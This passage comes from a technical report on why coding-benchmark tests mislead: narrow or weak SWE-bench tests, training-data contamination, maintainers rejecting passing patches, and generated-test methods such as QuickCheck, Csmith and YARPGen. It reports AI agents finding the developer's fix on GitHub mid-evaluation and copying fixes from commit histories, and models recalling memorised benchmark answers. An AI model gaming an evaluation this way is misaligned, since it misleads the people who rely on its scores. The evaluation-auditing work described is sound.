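The official suites were still slightly better than the agents' at finding known logic bugs. When rerun on programs they had previously rejected, the official suites caught 93.6%, against 91.9–93.2% for the agents' suites. The official figure is below 100% mainly because the count leaves out programs that only ran out of time. The comparison favours the official suites because it uses only programs they had already rejected.

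Public sample tests are much weaker. Language models wrote 596 programs that passed all the public samples for 41 problems from another contest site, Codeforces. Xie and colleagues found logic bugs in 63 of these programs (10.6%). That is a minimum, because they counted only bugs that at least one of their generated suites exposed.

Tests from real software projects have gaps for a different reason. A developer writes them with one particular fix in mind and doesn't have to anticipate every wrong alternative. SWE-bench, which includes the Verified subset used in earlier experiments, grades a model's patch with the tests that developers wrote for their own fix. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these tests often let through patches that don't resolve the reported problem.

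In a sample of 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones in *SWE-ABS*, 46 contained wrong logic and 29 fixed the main case but missed related code. Another 13 confused data types, such as text and numbers, and 12 failed at boundaries. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch that passed all the official tests but mishandled sorting when the programmer explicitly asked for an order other than the default. The tests had sorted records only by the default order.

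### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair tasks remained.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138:

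- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required a particular implementation and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for behaviour that the task description had not requested.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report was a request to show type information in diagrams. The developers' fix included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name although that name appears nowhere in the report. A patch that draws correct diagrams without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test runs.

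One example of a wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. Its developers fixed three bugs at once and wrote tests for all of them, but the benchmark's task description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer working from the descriptions would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The tests for those problems are unlikely to be too strict, because o3 kept passing them, but they could easily be too lenient.

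Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks for overspecified tests and flagged 117 (23%). The share was 20% for Django and 31% for SymPy, the two projects that supply the most tasks.

Hidden tests can be fair even if they surprise the programmer. *Relic* (2026) sets the useful rule that a benchmark may hide its test inputs but not its requirements. If a specification says that a program must read any valid JSON file, an unusual JSON file is a fair hidden test. If it lists JSON and CSV, a test with a YAML file is unfair because it adds a requirement. By this rule, the SymPy tests for the two undescribed bugs are unfair, while a leap-year test for 1900 is fair.

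### Contamination of SWE-bench

A hidden test suite also stops being hidden if a model was trained on the answers. This is a form of contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks, tests or solutions were in the model's training data. SWE-bench is at risk because its tasks come from public projects, and the developers' fixes and tests are on the internet, where AI companies collect training data.

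OpenAI tested for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 was given the task description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed about the task. When it found strong evidence of contamination, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away.

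GPT-5.2 produced the developers' fix when given a fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task's description and fix when given only that task's identifier. All three models were therefore trained on at least some of the benchmark, although OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced such strong evidence or how much this exposure raised each model's score.

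Contamination helps a model most when a test is too narrow, because the model can recall a name that the description leaves out. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that memory explained all 31, and a model can sometimes infer a name from a project's conventions.

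Earlier evidence came from the simpler exercises in HumanEval and MBPP. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), compared exercises that closely resembled the training data with those that resembled it least. Performance differed by 32–62.5%. Some of that difference may have a harmless cause, because exercises that appear often on the internet are probably also easier.

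Agents with internet access can also find the answer during the test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, excluded several runs from an August 2025 experiment because the agent had found the developer's fix on GitHub.

### What a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% can still mean

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

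An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and they classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Others had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which the engineers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

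Two other audits give figures of the same order. Aggarwal and Hu examined eight projects that supply 611 of the 731 tasks, and flagged 219 of those 611 (36%) for overspecified tests. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The audits counted different things, since an overspecified test doesn't always make a task unsolvable.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests could account for about 69 of those. The remaining 36 or more had other faults. To pass them, a model had to guess what the tests required, know the original fix, or benefit from a second fault that made the tests lenient.

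The number of broken tasks also limits how much of the progress could be spurious. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is a gain of about 417 tasks. Even if the earlier model had passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the later one had passed them all, the later model would still have solved 168 more sound tasks. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 35 percentage points.

This limit assumes that the models solved the sound tasks themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Much of the rise is therefore probably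 real, but 80.3% is not a good estimate of how often a model can do this kind of work, and a difference of a few points between two leading models means very little.

OpenAI's figure may also be too low. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so the figure leaves out any broken tasks among the other 445. Weak tests are the most likely to escape notice, because a wrong patch that passes produces no failure to investigate.

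### Names that the task never states

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measures how much unfair tests lower models' scores, which OpenAI's analyses do not. It uses SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents extend software through a series of dependent stages called milestones. The agent gets a written specification, and tests from the original project grade the result.

Ding built a tool that lists every name, file path and fixed piece of text on which a test depends, then checks whether an agent could have learned or inferred it. On held-out data, 89.2% of the dependencies the tool flagged were real, and it found 92.9% of the real dependencies present. It showed that in 25 of the 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the specification neither stated nor implied.

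Ding examined 35 published runs and compared build units, which are groups of code and tests that compile together. Units with such a hidden dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. The two groups could still differ in difficulty, so the 32-point gap alone doesn't prove that the missing names caused the extra failures. Ding tested this more directly by taking the project's own correct code and withholding one hidden name at a time. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

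Removing the affected tests left the ranking of systems largely unchanged, as with the image classifiers on new test sets. This benchmark can still help a buyer who only wants to know which agent is better. The scores are less reliable, and they changed within individual projects when Ding removed the tests. Agents that reproduced the original project's names also had an advantage, which could come from guessing well or from having seen the project in training.

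These hidden names got through a careful review. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes how annotators had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone from the specification alone, looked at the failed tests and added any convention that an agent could not infer. They revised 71% of the milestones at least once, but about 70% of the revisions removed details that gave away the implementation or the tests, and only 30% clarified or added requirements. An annotator who deletes a function's name to avoid giving away the answer may leave a test that nobody can pass without guessing that name.

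*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies this trade-off. Benchmark authors can list the function names used in the reference solution, but the list may also reveal how to solve the problem. Where possible, it is better to test only through commands or functions that the specification has to define anyway. Ding's comparison of four other benchmarks suggests that such planning helps. A third or more of the tasks had hidden dependencies when the specifications were release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none did when the benchmark's authors had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

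A missing name can still be the agent's fault. In FEATUREARC, the benchmark whose agents built features in stages, Wang and colleagues found that 236 of 1,304 failed stages failed because the hidden tests did not compile. The agents caused 228 of those failures, mostly by getting the names or types in an interface wrong. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the specification for that stage and another 30.5% were in an earlier one, so the agents had been given about three-quarters of them. An auditor who blamed the tests for every such failure would overlook many mistakes by the agents.

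### Changes that maintainers would merge

A patch can pass fair and thorough tests and still be unsuitable for a project, because maintainers also care about readable code, documentation and consistency with the rest of the project. They therefore apply a stricter standard than correctness when deciding whether to merge a patch (accept it into the main version).

In the August 2025 experiment, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes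 to fix a passing change, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original work across the tasks.

Four passing changes are too few to support a general rate, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. A later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed both problems. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged.

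METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so it would report a rate of 34% as 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

Some of those rejections were for wrong behaviour or for breaking other code, and others were only for poor style, so the 24-point difference overstates how often passing patches were incorrect. The stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* reject about one in five passing patches, which suggests that code quality explains much of the rest, though the two studies used different patches. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

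METR also had the maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task, whereas Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from the same three projects for strict tests. These results can both be right, because an unfair test rejects a correct patch only if the patch lacks the unstated detail, and many patches that fail an unfair test are also wrong for other reasons. With only 27 tasks in the sample, the true share of tasks with a valid rejected patch could also be as high as about 19%. METR's finding still suggests that counting flagged tasks exaggerates how many correct patches the tests reject.

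Some of what maintainers look for can be written as tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second suite that checks constraints of the kind reviewers impose. Of 644 patches from four models that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the second suite. Such tests are easier to repeat than a review by maintainers, but they cover only the constraints that someone has thought to write down.

### Published audit trails

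Most people who rely on a benchmark score never see any of this evidence. In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in an article accepted by the journal *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would accompany every score and disclose:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
- which names and other interface details the tests require without stating them
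- what the benchmark's authors did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks, if there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 4.6-point improvement depends on faulty tests.

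Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI's two audits for publishing overall findings without saying which tasks had which faults. Other developers could use that information to rescore their models on the sound tasks. Ding, by contrast, released lists of the affected tests and additions to the specifications, and Xie and colleagues published every faulty program they had counted in their AtCoder audit, so anyone can check the evidence.

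A detailed audit trail can leak answers into training data. Leaking the unstated names that tests require matters little if the benchmark's authors add them to the task descriptions, since every agent then gets them. Leaked inputs that exposed wrong programs are a bigger problem, because a developer could tune a model to them. Authors could publish the required names and the number of faults of each kind, and keep the new test inputs private.

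Auditing test suites is becoming less laborious. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that checks individual tasks for problems such as undeclared dependencies on the test environment. OpenAI's agents and engineers disagreed with each other about dozens of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that people should still check the results.

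Benchmark authors do not seem to have answered Ganhotra publicly. The auditor who wrote *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reported the faults in that benchmark to its repository and got no reply. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page of model scores, now carries the label "Flawed". The label warns readers, but they would need the task-by-task results to correct a score.

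## Tests generated from a specification or a reference implementation

Xie and colleagues' agents exposed faulty AtCoder programs by writing new inputs for each problem. A developer can automate this with a generator, a program that produces new inputs every time the tests run. Memorising earlier tests then doesn't help. The leap-year lookup table, which stores six answers and returns false for every other year, would pass a test of 20 randomly drawn years about 0.4% of the time. The short rule with no century exception would pass the same kind of test about 86% of the time, so fresh tests are much better at catching memorisation than rare mistakes.

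A new input comes without an expected answer, so the oracle has to work for any input. There are several ways to build such an oracle, and a function that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order can illustrate them all.

### Properties in place of stored answers

Property-based testing checks each output against a statement that should hold for every input. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced a tool of this kind for the programming language Haskell. It works as follows:

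1. The programmer writes the property as a short function that returns true or false.
2. A generator produces a random input, starting with small ones and gradually allowing larger ones.
3. QuickCheck runs the program on that input and evaluates the property.
4. If the property is false, QuickCheck prints the input as a counterexample. After 100 successes it stops and reports a pass.

An obvious property for sorting is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this property, and GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program that way. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out the empty list, but not a program that drops repeats and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If each number must also occur as often in the output as in the input, only a correct sort satisfies the property for every list.

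Even the full property can't expose a bug if the generator never produces an input that triggers it. A list of ten random numbers between −20 and 20, the range in one of Claessen and Hughes's examples, contains a repeat about 70% of the time. If the numbers range from one to a billion, only about one list in 22 million does, so the program that drops repeats would almost certainly pass.

Claessen and Hughes ran into this problem with a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that were out of order, which removed most of the longer ones. In one run of 100 tests, 81 used a list with at most one element. They fixed this by writing a custom generator that produces only ordered lists. They also report that the errors they found were split roughly evenly between generators, properties and programs, so a failed test is often the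 tester's mistake. Even then, a wrong property can reveal a misunderstanding of the program.

### Comparing two programs or two runs

Differential testing, which Ladybird's developers used to compare their C++ and Rust code, takes the expected answer from another program. For sorting, the tester runs the new function and a trusted library routine on the same random lists and investigates any difference. This catches the program that drops repeats, and nobody has to write a property. It misses any mistake that both programs make. If both compare numbers as text, as JavaScript's built-in sort does by default, both put 10 before 9 and the test passes.

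The comparison can also flag a correct program as wrong. If the task is to sort people by age and two of them are 30, two correct programs may list those two in different orders. The tester then needs a comparison that accepts either order, unless the specification requires a particular one.

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same program. In the terms used by *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022), the tester runs a source test case, changes its input to make a follow-up test case, and checks a metamorphic relation between them. For example, if a program is meant to sort numbers in ascending order, shuffling the input should not change the output, and adding 10 to every number in the input should raise every number in the output by 10. A program that sorts in descending order by mistake satisfies both relations. Adding a number larger than all the others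 exposes the mistake, because the new number should come last in the output but comes first.

*Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the 1998 report that proposed the method, describes it as a way to make further use of tests that have apparently passed, without assuming an oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct). The method is most useful for programs such as simulations, where nobody knows the correct output but people can predict how a change in the input should affect the output.

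### Every input up to a size limit

Bounded-exhaustive testing uses every input up to a chosen size instead of a random selection. Zemín and colleagues' 125 triples for the median program are an example. For sorting, the 341 lists of up to four numbers that use only the values 1 to 4 include every possible ordering and every pattern of ties. If a sort only compares and moves its inputs, passing all 341 tests shows that it is correct for any list of up to four numbers.

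A program that sorts lists of up to four numbers and leaves longer ones unchanged would also pass. Programs written in good faith can have a similar fault, because many library routines use a simple method for short lists and a faster one for long lists, and small tests may never run the faster method. Raising the limit soon makes exhaustive testing impractical, since there are 10 billion lists of ten numbers that use the values 1 to 10.

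### How Csmith and YARPGen write valid C programs

C compilers suit differential testing well, because several independent ones exist and they should all follow the same standard. Suitable test programs are hard to generate, however, because the C99 version of the standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as exceeding the largest value a signed number can hold, and a compiler may do anything with a program that triggers one. A talk on YARPGen published by the open-source compiler project LLVM (2022) gives an example that sets `x` to 1, runs `x = x++ + ++x` and prints `x`. Intel's compiler produced 5 and LLVM's produced 4, and the standard allows both. Another 52 kinds of behaviour are unspecified, which means the compiler can choose between several results.

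*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how Csmith avoids both problems. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, choosing at random among the constructs that C allows at each point. Before keeping a new piece, it analyses which variables the piece may read or change and what each pointer may point to. It drops the piece if, for example, a pointer might point to a variable that no longer exists. It can't predict every value, so it wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow while the program runs. The finished program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables.

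Csmith doesn't supply the correct checksum, so the tester compiles the program with several compilers, or with different settings of one compiler, and compares the results. If one result differs from the rest, it is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output, but they note that this method could not detect a mistake shared by every compiler.

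YARPGen avoids undefined behaviour by calculating the value of every expression as it generates the program. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) lists replacements for unsafe operations. Suppose `a` is 2,000,000,000 and `b` is 1,000,000,000, both stored as 32-bit signed numbers. Their sum exceeds the limit of 2,147,483,647, so YARPGen changes `a + b` to `a - b`. The program then needs no safety checks while it runs, which leaves plain arithmetic that the compiler can try to optimise.

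The researchers tested these replacement rules on all 4-bit values, a method called bounded-exhaustive testing. Two 4-bit numbers make only 256 pairs, compared with about 18 quintillion for 32-bit numbers. They then proved some of the rules for full-size values with Z3, an automatic theorem prover.

YARPGen tracks every value, so it can predict the correct checksum, and a single compiler's output can be enough to show a mistake. Regehr describes it as having, in effect, a built-in interpreter. Livinskii and colleagues still compared compilers with each other in their own testing, because developers need a failing program cut down to a few lines, and each cut could change the correct checksum. Testers can compile the shortened program with two compilers and compare the results, whereas they would have to update a stored checksum every time.

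### Bugs in production compilers

Yang and colleagues spent three years running Csmith on compilers that people used for real work. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the commercial compilers did both within a few hours. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. One version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu Linux compiled a function so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

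The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, and measuring code coverage would not have revealed the gap. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's suite raised its statement coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%. Most of the bugs were probably in code that the suite already ran, but Csmith's programs ran it with different values or in different combinations. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues found the largest number of distinct crashes with programs averaging 81 kilobytes. They think this is partly because large programs combine more features. SpecBench's hidden tests also exposed failures by combining features.

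By early 2011, Csmith could find no more miscompilations in the development version of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, despite about six years of processor time.

### The rule of three

If a program passes n independent tests from a generator, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most about 3/n of the inputs the generator produces. A program that fails on a share f of those inputs has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. This chance is roughly e^(−fn) when f is small, and it drops to 5% when fn is about 3.

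This is the rule of three. QuickCheck's 100 tests give a limit of 3%. The 19 insertion tests that used more than one element give a limit of about 15% for such lists. Regehr's 200,000 clean Csmith runs on the repaired version of Claude's C Compiler give 0.0015%, the one in 66,000 mentioned earlier.

That last figure covers only programs that Csmith can generate, in the proportions it generates them. The 2011 version could not produce strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so a compiler that got every floating-point division wrong could pass any number of that version's programs. Csmith also generates only valid programs, so Regehr's run did not test the compiler's main weakness on SpecBench, which was failing to reject invalid ones.

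Failure rates also depend on how the tester sets up the generator. Yang and colleagues warn that the crash rate is "easy to game". They could raise it by making Csmith generate more code that triggers known bugs, and a compiler's developers could reduce it to zero by removing error messages and always reporting success.

### Programs fitted to a generator

A search loop can't memorise tests that don't exist yet, but it can still fit a program to the kinds of test the generator produces. If the generator never makes a list of more than 100 numbers, a program that sorts only lists up to that length will pass every test, however many are generated.

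Ordinary debugging has a similar effect. Groce and Regehr describe software becoming "immune" to a fuzzer as developers fix the bugs it finds, after which a different fuzzer finds many more. Developers first fix the bugs that a generator triggers most often, leaving those it rarely or never triggers. In Yang and colleagues' test of a million programs, LLVM's miscompilation rate fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Its developers had been fixing bugs found with Csmith, so the fall overstates how much the compiler improved on other code.

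YARPGen later found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. Livinskii and colleagues conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, even though the compiler still contains many. The original YARPGen could barely generate loops. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr rebuilt it to test loop optimisations and found another 122 bugs (*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*). Some of the bugs in both studies may have been in code added since the earlier tests.

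A generator can delay this by varying the kinds of program it produces. YARPGen randomises 23 parameters for each program, so the smallest integer type might account for 85% of the variables in one program and only 3% in the next. Such variation would not stop deliberate test gaming. A compiler could recognise the overflow-checking functions in Csmith's programs and switch off its riskier optimisations, much as the old Fortran compiler recognised "DONGARRA". A second generator with a different design would help check for both problems.

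### Tests generated for contest problems

Contest sites usually keep their official tests private, so anyone who wants to train or grade a model on their problems has to generate new ones. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, did this for about 26,600 problems and called the result HardTests. They had GPT-4o produce inputs in several ways:

- It wrote ten small inputs directly.
- It wrote a program that generates random inputs within the permitted ranges.
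- If the answers fell into categories such as "Yes" and "No", it wrote a separate generator for each category instead, so that a program that always printed "No" would fail.
- It described plausible wrong or slow solutions, then wrote generators for inputs that would defeat them.

Inputs designed to expose slow solutions matter because random inputs rarely trigger the worst case. The simplest form of quicksort, a common sorting method, makes about 25 million comparisons to sort a typical shuffled list of a million numbers, but about 500 billion if the list is already sorted.

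Another program written by GPT-4o removed illegal inputs. The expected outputs came from up to eight correct solutions written by people, two of which had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For about a quarter of the problems, GPT-4o also wrote a function to judge the output, because simple text comparison would have rejected some valid answers.

The researchers then compared the tests' verdicts with the official verdicts on 1,253 problems. The table shows the results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, averaged over four levels of difficulty. TACO is an earlier collection of contest problems with tests.

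| Tests | Passing programs that were correct | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| With random and category generators added | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| With inputs aimed at wrong or slow solutions added | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Each addition made a pass more trustworthy and led the tests to reject almost no additional correct programs. But on the hardest problems, only 55.9% of the small model's passing programs were correct, against 82.4% of GPT-4o's. Both models' programs ran on the same tests, so the gap is consistent with the earlier calculation that a pass is weaker evidence when correct candidates are rare. For programs written by people, on a different set of problems, a pass on HardTests was slightly less reliable than a pass on TACO (79.1% against 81.5%), although HardTests accepted far more of the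 correct programs.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, against each set of tests, using about 5,000 problems and rewarding it for programs that passed every test. On 105 other problems, the share it could solve within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with HardTests, but only to 57.1% with TACO. Its success rate at the first attempt changed by the equivalent of only one or two problems in either case. This is modest evidence that optimising against better tests produces better programs on new problems.

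The method needs existing correct solutions. Of the problems that He and colleagues collected, 68% had at least one, but most new software has none. Xie and colleagues' audit showed that accepted solutions can also be wrong.

### Checks that agents write from prose

If there is no program to trust, someone has to turn the written specification into checks. *SPECGUARDBENCH* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents do this on 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. Each agent received one requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation, and was told to follow the requirement rather than the implementation. It then wrote checks and a generator of situations in which to run them.

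The researchers ran these checks on the project's correct code, on a version that violated the requirement, and on at least one alternative that differed only in ways the requirement allowed. An agent handled a task faithfully if its checks rejected the violation and accepted every other version. The alternatives make this stricter than *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 property-based testing problems in which a test only has to fail on a faulty library and pass on the corrected one, so a test that copies irrelevant details of the corrected library can still succeed.

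| Model | Missed the violation | Rejected a valid version | Handled faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 25.8% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.2% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

On some tasks, agents both missed violations and raised false alarms. GLM-5.3 was slightly more faithful than GPT-5.6-sol because it raised fewer false alarms, but counting only detected violations would have put GPT-5.6-sol well ahead. The violations were harder to catch than typical bugs because the researchers kept only those that the projects' own tests had missed. But each task had only a few versions to judge, so some checks that counted as faithful may fail on other versions.

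Most of the errors came from the checks rather than the choice of situations. When the researchers replaced the situations with ones known to expose the violations, the checks by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed about three-quarters of the violations they had missed before.

The agents also copied the reference implementation. When Zhong, Chen and colleagues gave them the violating version as the reference on a sample of 100 tasks, the share they handled faithfully fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 detected 33% of the violations, down from 66%, because when one of its checks rejected the reference, it usually decided the check was wrong. GPT-5.6-sol usually decided the reference was wrong and still detected 78%, down from 83%. But its checks rejected the project's correct code on 29% of tasks, up from 4%.

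*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) reports few false alarms from an agent that reads the documentation of Python packages, writes properties and flags the bugs they expose. That agent chose which functions to test and could revise a property if a failure looked like a false alarm, whereas the agents in SpecGuardBench had to produce checks for every requirement they received. A developer looking for bugs can skip doubtful cases, but a search loop must pass or fail every version.

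## Hidden and rotating test sets

Generated tests need an oracle that works on any input, and coding agents still write unreliable oracles. A grader can instead write ordinary tests and keep them secret. The developer then can't copy the expected answers or keep editing the program until those tests pass. Secrecy doesn't correct a wrong expected answer, though, or make the tests resemble real use.

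The protection is also temporary. It weakens each time the grader reports a score, and it ends when the tests or their answers appear where a developer or a model can read them. "Hidden" sometimes means only that an agent can't see the tests while it works, and anyone else may be able to download them, including a company training the next model.

### Four ways to hold tests back

| Arrangement | What it measures | What it can't show |
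|---|---|---|
| Hidden suite for the same task | Whether one program meets its specification beyond the public tests | How well its author would do on another task |
| Private set of different tasks | How well a model handles work it hasn't seen | Whether a program it has already written is correct |
| Set replaced on a schedule | How well a model handles tasks newer than its training data | Whether a higher score means better models or easier tasks |
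| Set used a single time | How well one finished program or model performs, without any tuning to that set | Whether the next version is better |

For the leap-year function, a hidden suite would test other years, while a private set of tasks might include writing a function that finds the date of Easter. A model could pass the Easter task even though its leap-year function fails for 1900. Someone who wants to use a particular program therefore needs the hidden suite, while someone choosing between models needs new tasks.

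### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had published when its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so that an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. That leaves no usable problems for a model trained on data from 2026, so the method works only as long as someone keeps adding new ones.

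SWE-bench-Live does the same for bug reports from real projects. It started in 2025 with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on reports filed since the start of 2024, and its developers planned to add more each month. Software finds the reports and sets up each project so that its tests run. At launch, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

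SWE-rebench, run by the cloud-computing company Nebius, also gathers bug reports and their fixes automatically. It marks any result that includes tasks dated before the model's release. Every model runs in the same simple agent program and attempts the whole set five times. Harbor, a platform for running such benchmarks, lists 860 SWE-rebench tasks, divided by month.

Small monthly test sets give unstable scores. AI-Radar (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 tasks from January 2026. A month later, in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* update, the same model solved 65.3% of 57 tasks. The model had not changed, but Nebius had replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* (2026). Even without that change, chance in which tasks were chosen could move the difference between the two scores by up to about 19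 points either way. Nebius has since used larger batches, including one of 110 tasks from March to May described in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026). A score of 60% on a batch that size still has a margin of error of about 9 points.

AI Productivity argues that contamination hides real differences between models, because the top six were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench. But on 57 tasks, six points is a difference of three or four tasks, which chance could easily produce.

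### Contamination or harder tasks

A model that scores lower on new tasks than on old ones may have memorised the old answers, or the new tasks may be harder. A control model whose training data ended before either set appeared can help to separate the two explanations, because it can't have memorised answers to either.

Suppose the control solves 50% of the old tasks and 42% of the new ones, while a newer model solves 70% of the old and 50% of the new. The control's 8-point drop suggests that harder tasks account for about 8 points of the newer model's 20-point drop. Contamination could account for the other 12. This estimate is rough because models of different strength may not lose the same number of points when tasks get harder.

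LiveCodeBench provided early evidence of this kind. Some DeepSeek models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after about August 2023, but showed no similar drop on problems from the other sites. The scores of GPT models from the same period stayed fairly steady. Contamination is a more likely explanation than harder contests, which should have lowered all the models' scores on every site.

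The 24-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live is harder to interpret. The agent solved about 23% of SWE-bench-Live tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, and 19% of those from other projects, so unfamiliar projects explain little of the gap. Memorised fixes may explain some of the rest, but so may the way the tasks were selected. People screened Verified for clear, solvable tasks, whereas SWE-bench-Live was assembled automatically. SWE-rebench's developers likewise expect lower scores on their benchmark than on Verified because some of their automatically collected tasks may be unsolvable.

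### The private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

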